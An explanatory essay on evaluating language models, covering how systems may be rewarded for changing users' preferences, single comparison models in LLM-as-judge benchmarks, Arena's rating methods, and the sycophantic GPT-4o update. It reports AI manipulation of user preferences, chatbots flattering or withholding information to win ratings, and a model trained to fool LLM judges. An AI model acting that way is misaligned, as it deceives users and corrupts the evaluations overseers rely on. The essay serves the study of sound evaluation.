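### A person's preferences as the reference point

Designers also have to choose a reference point when a system's behavior affects what its user wants. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this with a reward function for the person that can change at each step. They say that a system influences the person if the reward function changes differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

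In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. At first he dislikes them and rates each showing at −100. After one showing he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each showing at 100. If the system stops, he loses interest again after one step. Suppose doing nothing always scores 0. The table gives the total score for showing Bob conspiracy theories on each of five steps.

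| Preferences used to judge each step | Bob starts out uninterested | Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| His initial preferences | −500 | 500 |
| His final preferences | 500 | 500 |
| His preferences at that moment | 300 | 500 |
| The preferences he would have had without the system | −500 | −300 |

Final preferences reward influence most directly, because the converted Bob approves of everything that led to his conversion, so influence increases reward even if there is only one step. With momentary preferences, the system loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so influence yields a net gain from the third step on. More generally, Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a class of simple cases where influence is permanent, a system that plans far enough ahead will influence a person if doing so would raise the person's average rating in the long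 run.

Planning over shorter periods is only a partial solution. Clickbait can raise a user's engagement immediately but reduce their trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

Judging the system by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system does best by keeping him one, even though he would have lost interest by himself. Asking him again later may not help, because the system has already shaped his answer, so the new reference point includes the effects of past influence, as the stepwise baseline does.

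Using the preferences Bob would have had without the system as the baseline avoids this lock-in, but it can still reward the system for influencing people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet. He would never pursue this ambition on his own, so without the system it would stay the same. If an AI assistant motivates him to become a poet, he will dislike the life and rate it at −10 per step. Both his initial preferences and those he would have had without the system favor making him a poet and encouraging him to remain one.

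Current methods resemble these choices only loosely. Carroll and colleagues compare maximizing clicks in a recommender system to judging by momentary preferences. They compare training a reward model once and then optimizing it to judging by initial preferences. The usual way of training chatbots from human feedback is, in their comparison, like judging by final preferences, because people rate a response after reading it. A chatbot can therefore earn a higher rating by flattering people or hiding information from them.

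The model also provides no way to tell which influence is bad. The numbers in Bob's example would be the same if the system were a tutor and Bob a student who came to love a subject he had dreaded. The preferences he would have had without the tutor are a poor standard for judging the lessons.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find problems with all of them. One of their own proposals accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. This rule permits influence that is favored under all of those preferences, but it can be too cautious to be useful. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

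## Comparison models in evaluations

Many benchmarks score a language model by how often a judge prefers its responses to those of a single comparison model. In a test of 22 comparison models, the strongest one gave the least accurate ranking. Benchmarks sometimes replace their comparison models, which makes old and new scores hard to compare. A developer that tests each release only against the previous one may see a series of wins that a test against an older version would not confirm.

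### One model as the yardstick

Comparing every pair of models soon takes too many judgments. Twenty-two models make 231 pairs, so on a benchmark with 750 prompts, the judge, usually another language model, would have to make 173,250 comparisons. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard instead each score every model by its win rate against a single comparison model, counting a tie as half a win. Adding a model to a 750-prompt benchmark then takes 750 comparisons, however many models are already on the list.

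If preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, every comparison model gives the same ranking, apart from noise. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested how well this holds in practice. Five language models judged every pair of 22 models on Arena-Hard v2.0, making 866,250 judgments in all. For each judge, the researchers ranked the models by the results of the full tournament, then by win rate against a single comparison model, using each of the 22 in turn.

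To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, agreement with the full tournament ranged from .957 to .818. These are five of the 22 comparison models:

| Comparison model | τ with the full tournament | Pairs in the opposite order | τ with the human ranking | Informative prompts |
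|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | .957 | 5 of 231 | .514 | 57.8% |
| o3-mini | .948 | 6 of 231 | .486 | 61.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | .905 | 11 of 231 | .581 | 59.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | .827 | 20 of 231 | .448 | 50.9% |
| o3 | .818 | 21 of 231 | .324 | 45.5% |

The strongest model in the pool, o3, was the worst comparison model under all five judges. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts gave little information about which of the other models was better. A very weak comparison model has the opposite problem, because almost every model beats it.

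A prompt is informative about two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the comparison model. Suppose the only verdicts are win and loss, and the comparison model beats a share q of a large pool of models on some prompt. That prompt is informative about 2q(1 − q) of the pairs in the pool, which is 50% at q = 0.5 and 18% at q = 0.9. The percentages in the table are higher because the judges also distinguished clear wins from narrow ones.

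The human ranking comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of responses. Even DeepSeek-V3's full tournament had a τ of only .495 with it, so the two rankings ordered about a quarter of the model pairs differently. A better comparison model therefore helps to reproduce the judge's ranking, which may differ from people's. Qwen3 32B had a higher τ with the human ranking than the full tournament did, but one of 22 comparison models could do so by chance.

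Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of comparison model matters about as much as the choice of judge. The best and worst judges differed by .18 in their agreement with people, while the best and worst comparison models differed by .18 to .31, depending on the judge. These gaps are not quite comparable, because there were 22 comparison models and only five judges, and the gap between best and worst usually grows with the number of options.

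Their sample-size calculation is more worrying for anyone who reads small differences off a leaderboard. Suppose one model is slightly better than another, and gets the better verdict on 55% of the informative prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the number of informative prompts must be

n = ( (1.645 · 0.5 + 0.842 · √(0.55 · 0.45)) / 0.05 )² ≈ 617

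At best, 61% of prompts are informative, so the benchmark would need 1,012 prompts to detect a small edge between models, or 1,372 with o3 as the comparison model. Arena-Hard v2.0 has 750. Detecting a larger edge of 60% takes 251 prompts, or 341 with o3, so the benchmark is big enough to separate models that clearly differ. A test that also uses the size of each win needs fewer prompts, but still 930 for the small edge in a typical case.

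With only three models, there is no reason to use an outside comparison model. Three models make three pairs, so comparing them directly takes as many judgments as comparing each with an outside model.

### Circular verdicts and unstable rankings

Some of the disagreement between comparison models comes from inconsistent judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) ran a full tournament among 20 models on AlpacaEval's prompts and looked for circular verdicts within groups of three models. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, verdicts were circular on 4.0% of prompts for three models of very different quality and on 8.5% for three of similar quality. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker judge, they were circular on 20% to 23% of prompts for every group.

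Much of this was position bias, a judge's tendency to favor a response because of where it appears in the prompt. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, response order affected at least one of the three verdicts on more than 96% of prompts. GPT-4 Turbo was more consistent, and judging each pair in both orders gave 17% to 44% fewer circular verdicts than judging it in one random order. GPT-4 Turbo still gave some circular verdicts on prompts where the order made no difference.

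These three-model cycles averaged out over the whole benchmark, but the win rates still did not quite fit the Bradley-Terry model. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. Bradley-Terry would therefore predict that GPT-4 Turbo also won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

Small mismatches like this were enough to change the models' ranking. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the comparison model in turn, and only 20% of models had the same rank every time. On average, two of these rankings gave 61% of models the same rank. These figures make the rankings look less stable than they are, because swapping two neighboring models changes two ranks, and moving one model up five places changes six.

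A ranking can depend on the comparison model even if no verdicts are circular. Suppose half of a benchmark's prompts are about coding and half about writing, and the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly for each kind. Model A scores 2 for coding and 0 for writing, and model B scores 0 and 2. One possible comparison model scores 3 and 0, and another scores 0 and 3.

| | Against the strong coder | Against the strong writer |
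|---|---|---|
| A's win rate | 38% | 46% |
| B's win rate | 46% | 38% |

When the comparison model is a strong coder, it beats both A and B on most coding prompts, so A's advantage in coding adds few wins, while B's advantage in writing adds many. The benchmark therefore gives coding less weight than its share of the prompts.

Xu and colleagues propose a round-robin tournament that compares every model with every other, then fit a Bradley-Terry model to all the results. The tournament raised Kendall's τ with Chatbot Arena's ranking from .632 to .684, or from .821 to .863 when they also corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. The length correction improved agreement far more than the tournament did, so on AlpacaEval, the judge's length preference was a bigger problem than the choice of comparison model.

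One proposed tournament reduces the number of matchups by pairing a new model with opponents close to its estimated strength, much as in a Swiss-system chess tournament. Adding a model to a list of 20 then takes five matchups instead of 19, and the rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as those from the full set of matchups.

### Replacing the comparison model

Both benchmarks have had to replace their comparison models as newer models outgrew them.

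| Benchmark | Comparison model | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | o3-mini for hard prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing | GPT-4.1 |

On the first AlpacaEval leaderboard, GPT-4 won 95.3% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003, Claude won 88.4% and ChatGPT won 86.1%, which left little room for better models to score higher. If GPT-4 had become the comparison model and nothing else had changed, the Bradley-Terry model would predict scores of 50% for GPT-4, 27% for Claude and 23% for ChatGPT. The order would stay the same, but the gap between GPT-4 and Claude would grow from 7 points to 23.

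That conversion subtracts GPT-4's log-odds from every other model's, and it works only if the judge stays the same. AlpacaEval 2.0 changed both the judge and the comparison model, so no such formula links the two leaderboards. The maintainers later made a correction for response length the default, which changed scores again even though the comparison model stayed the same. They kept both leaderboards and a setting that runs the old version, so anyone can still repeat an old test.

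Arena-Hard changed even more. The first version had 500 prompts and compared models with GPT-4-0314. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* lists o1-mini at the top, with a score of 0.79. Ecosyste.ms' *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a copy of the project's documentation, lists GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The second version has new comparison models, a new judge and 250 creative writing prompts. A model could therefore score 79% on the first version and 60% on the second without having become worse.

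According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, AlpacaEval's official leaderboard did not change between December 27, 2024, and October 2026, so it contains none of the leading models from 2025 or 2026. The software added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge in August 2025, but results from that judge are not comparable with the published ones.

Developers still report results on Arena-Hard v2.0. NVIDIA's model card for Nemotron 3 Super lists scores of 73.9%, 75.2% and 90.3% for three models. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' pool, o3-mini was the most informative comparison model because it was near the middle. It is unlikely to be near the middle of a pool of models that beat it three times out of four. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore advise benchmark designers to keep changing the comparison model to suit the models under test. This improves each ranking but makes results harder to compare over time.

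### Ratings from a changing pool

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has no single comparison model. Visitors type a prompt, read responses from two unnamed models and vote. The operators fit a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and convert the scores to a scale like the one for chess ratings, on which

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

A model rated 100 points above another beats it 64% of the time. Only differences between ratings matter, so the operators fix the scale by holding one model's rating constant. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, that model is Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114.

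Mixtral doesn't change, but the voters and their prompts do. If visitors begin to ask more coding questions, which Mixtral handles badly, a typical rival's win rate against it might rise from 75% to 80%. The rival's rating would then rise by 50 points even though the rival had not improved.

LMArena found changes of this kind in data from April to July 2025. The shares of coding and other hard prompts had grown. A new interface also let visitors continue a conversation after voting, with two new models receiving the winning response as context. About 70% of votes were the first in a conversation. Including the later votes lowered the ratings of all the Gemini models and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. The Gemini models did better in later rounds if the earlier response had come from another Gemini model, so a model's rating depended partly on which model had written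 the earlier response.

The pool of models also changes. LayerLens (2025), a summary by an evaluation company, reports that 205 of the 243 public models once listed had left active use, many without an announcement. Votes can then connect a new model to an old one only through the models in between. If each link has an independent error of 10 points, a chain of four links has an error of 20 points. If preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, retiring some models can also change the ratings of those that remain. This happened in the earlier example of circular preferences when one pair was missing from the data.

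The LayerLens figures come from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the best-known criticism of Arena. Its main complaint is that a few companies could test many private versions of a model, publish the best score and withdraw the others. One company tested 27 versions. If 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after the release would remove this overestimate, but not any real advantage from having picked the version that Arena's voters like best.

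In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena thanked its critics, promised improvements and disputed several of their claims. It confirmed that the best models appear in more battles, explaining that this gives visitors a better experience. LMArena had already disclosed this in its published policy, and it pointed out that models from smaller providers still appear regularly. This answers the charge of favoritism better than the statistical concern, since more battles still mean more data for the companies whose models are already on top.

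Arena's rules have since become stricter. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on April 30, 2026, limits the leaderboard to models that are generally available to the public. Arena also publishes its ranking code and some of its data, and it has logged every change of method since July 2025. It now gives each model a range of possible ranks alongside its score. The availability rule keeps private versions off the leaderboard, but a company could still compare several versions elsewhere and release the one that voters are likely to prefer.

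### Testing each release against the last

For a company that updates a chatbot every few months, the natural comparison model is the version already in use. Suppose each of ten new releases wins 55% of its comparisons with the one before. Under the Bradley-Terry model the odds multiply, so the last release should beat the original with odds of

(0.55/0.45)^10 = 7.4 to 1

or a win rate of 88%. A direct test between the two could give a very different result for several reasons.

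Suppose each of ten successive releases beats the one before it in 55% of comparisons. Multiplying the odds gives the last release an implied win rate of 88% against the original model. If each 55% comes from 1,000 comparisons, noise gives the implied win rate a 95% range of about 83% to 92%. Selection can cause a larger error. If a company tests ten candidates that are all exactly as good as its current model, on 200 prompts each, and releases the one with the most wins, that candidate will score about 55% by luck alone. After ten such releases, the implied win rate is 88%, but the real one is 50%.

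The gains may also be uneven across tasks. Suppose every release wins against its predecessor on 60% of coding prompts and 50% of writing prompts, with equal numbers of each, for an overall win rate of 55%. After ten releases, the model wins against the original on 98% of coding prompts and still 50% of writing prompts, so a direct test gives 74%. Chaining the overall win rates gives a higher figure, even though every measurement is exact and every release is a real improvement.

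A preference for a little more of some quality may not extend to a lot more. Judges might always prefer the slightly warmer of two chatbots, yet find ten such increases together unbearable. If each of ten releases were slightly warmer than the last, each would beat its predecessor, but the tenth would lose to the original. Xu and colleagues found no such cycle among their 20 models, but those came from many developers, and nobody had chosen each one for beating the one before.

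### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update had passed its comparisons, but the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began to restore the previous version three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

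Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good. The company also ran A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new model and compare their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Those users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the positive results. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

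The accounts do not establish that this failure came from testing each release against the last. Neither names the comparison model in the A/B tests, though it was probably the version then in use, as in most A/B tests. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within a year, but it doesn't say whether sycophancy built up over them or appeared all at once.

An older comparison model might not have helped either. If users in a short test prefer the more agreeable answer, a sycophantic model could beat an old version by even more than it beats the current one. The tests lacked a measure of sycophancy. OpenAI has since added one to its launch process and promised to block releases over behavioral problems even when A/B tests look good.

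### How scores become training targets

A comparison model can still shape the final model indirectly, because developers use evaluation results to decide which version to keep. Suppose a laboratory saves 20 checkpoints, tests each against last year's chatbot and releases the one with the highest win rate. Last year's chatbot has then influenced the result much as an opponent in training would. In the coding and writing example, a laboratory choosing between A and B will pick B if its comparison model is a strong coder and A if it is a strong writer. The comparison model has the same kind of influence when developers use win rates to choose the penalty strength β, the mix of training data or the number of training steps.

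AlpacaEval's documentation recommends the benchmark for quick, repeated testing during development, but advises against using it to decide whether to release a model. The distinction is hard to maintain, because dozens of development decisions based on the score have already shaped the model by the time anyone decides whether to release it.

Selection alone can overoptimize a proxy. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a reward model to pick the best of N answers to grade-school math problems. As N grew, the chosen answer's score kept rising, but its accuracy could peak and then fall. The model that produced the answers stayed fixed, but choosing among checkpoints by a flawed score carries the same risk. One of their rules uses separate data to estimate the true improvement for each N, with a margin for error.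 It keeps the original model's first answer unless even the low end of the estimated range for some N shows an improvement. A laboratory could apply the same rule to checkpoints.

Developers can also train for a leaderboard on purpose. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in Arena that differed from the public release. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's operators as saying that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. The operators added the public version to the leaderboard and changed their rules.

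A model can learn to beat a benchmark that it never trained on. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to get high scores from a judge that reasons before scoring. The model learned a type of response that fools language-model judges in general. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard v2.0, it won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above far more capable models, although it did not write well. Using a different comparison model would probably not have exposed the problem, because a judge fooled by this type of response is likely to prefer it to almost any honest one.

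### Keeping scores comparable

As in self-play, the simplest safeguard is to test each release against several old versions, including the first. This can reveal cycles, chains of lucky wins, and gains confined to one kind of prompt. If the set of prompts is fixed, developers can reuse an old model's saved responses instead of keeping it running. AlpacaEval does this with responses from text-davinci-003.

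Comparison models become less useful as they age. The standard error of a measured log-odds is 1/√(n · p(1 − p)), where p is the win rate and n is the number of prompts. At a win rate of 95%, a test needs more than five times as many prompts as at 50% for the same precision. Comparisons with an old version can therefore show that a new release is still far better, but they can't easily rank the latest two.

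Using several comparison models reduces the dependence on any one of them. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiments, rankings moved closer to the full tournament as more comparison models were added. But a single comparison model chosen at random already gave a τ of about .92, while using the strongest model gave only .82, so avoiding a bad choice helps considerably even with just one. They found that ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative candidates. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, Arena now ties scores on its newer leaderboard of AI agents to a group of established comparison models from one edition to the next, so that a model's score is less likely to drop for reasons unrelated to the model.

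When a benchmark has to change its comparison model or judge, its maintainers can score the same models under the old and new rules. If only the comparison model has changed and the Bradley-Terry model holds, every model's log-odds will shift by the same amount, so scoring one model both ways is enough to measure the shift. Scoring three or four also tests whether the shift is the same for each. Shifts of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0 would support a simple conversion, while shifts of 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8 would mean that the new benchmark measures something different. When Arena changed its measure of how reliably agents use a computer's command line in October 2026, many models' scores shifted. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains the new definition and says Arena will recalculate earlier scores under it.

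None of these methods would have caught the problem with GPT-4o if users liked flattery. Catching it requires an absolute criterion, such as a limit on how often a model endorses a false belief, which is no easier to meet when the previous release was worse. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Instruct* (2024) uses absolute ratings of several qualities instead of comparing two responses. On October 8, 2026, Arena introduced an index of specific failures, which its *Product Changelog* lists as unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion.

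Absolute ratings still need a judge, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues note that such ratings are worse at separating similar models and vary more when the judge or its instructions change. A judge that gives absolute ratings can also be just as easy to fool as one that compares responses. The judge used to train Liu and colleagues' small Llama model, for example, rated each response by itself on a scale from 0 to 9.
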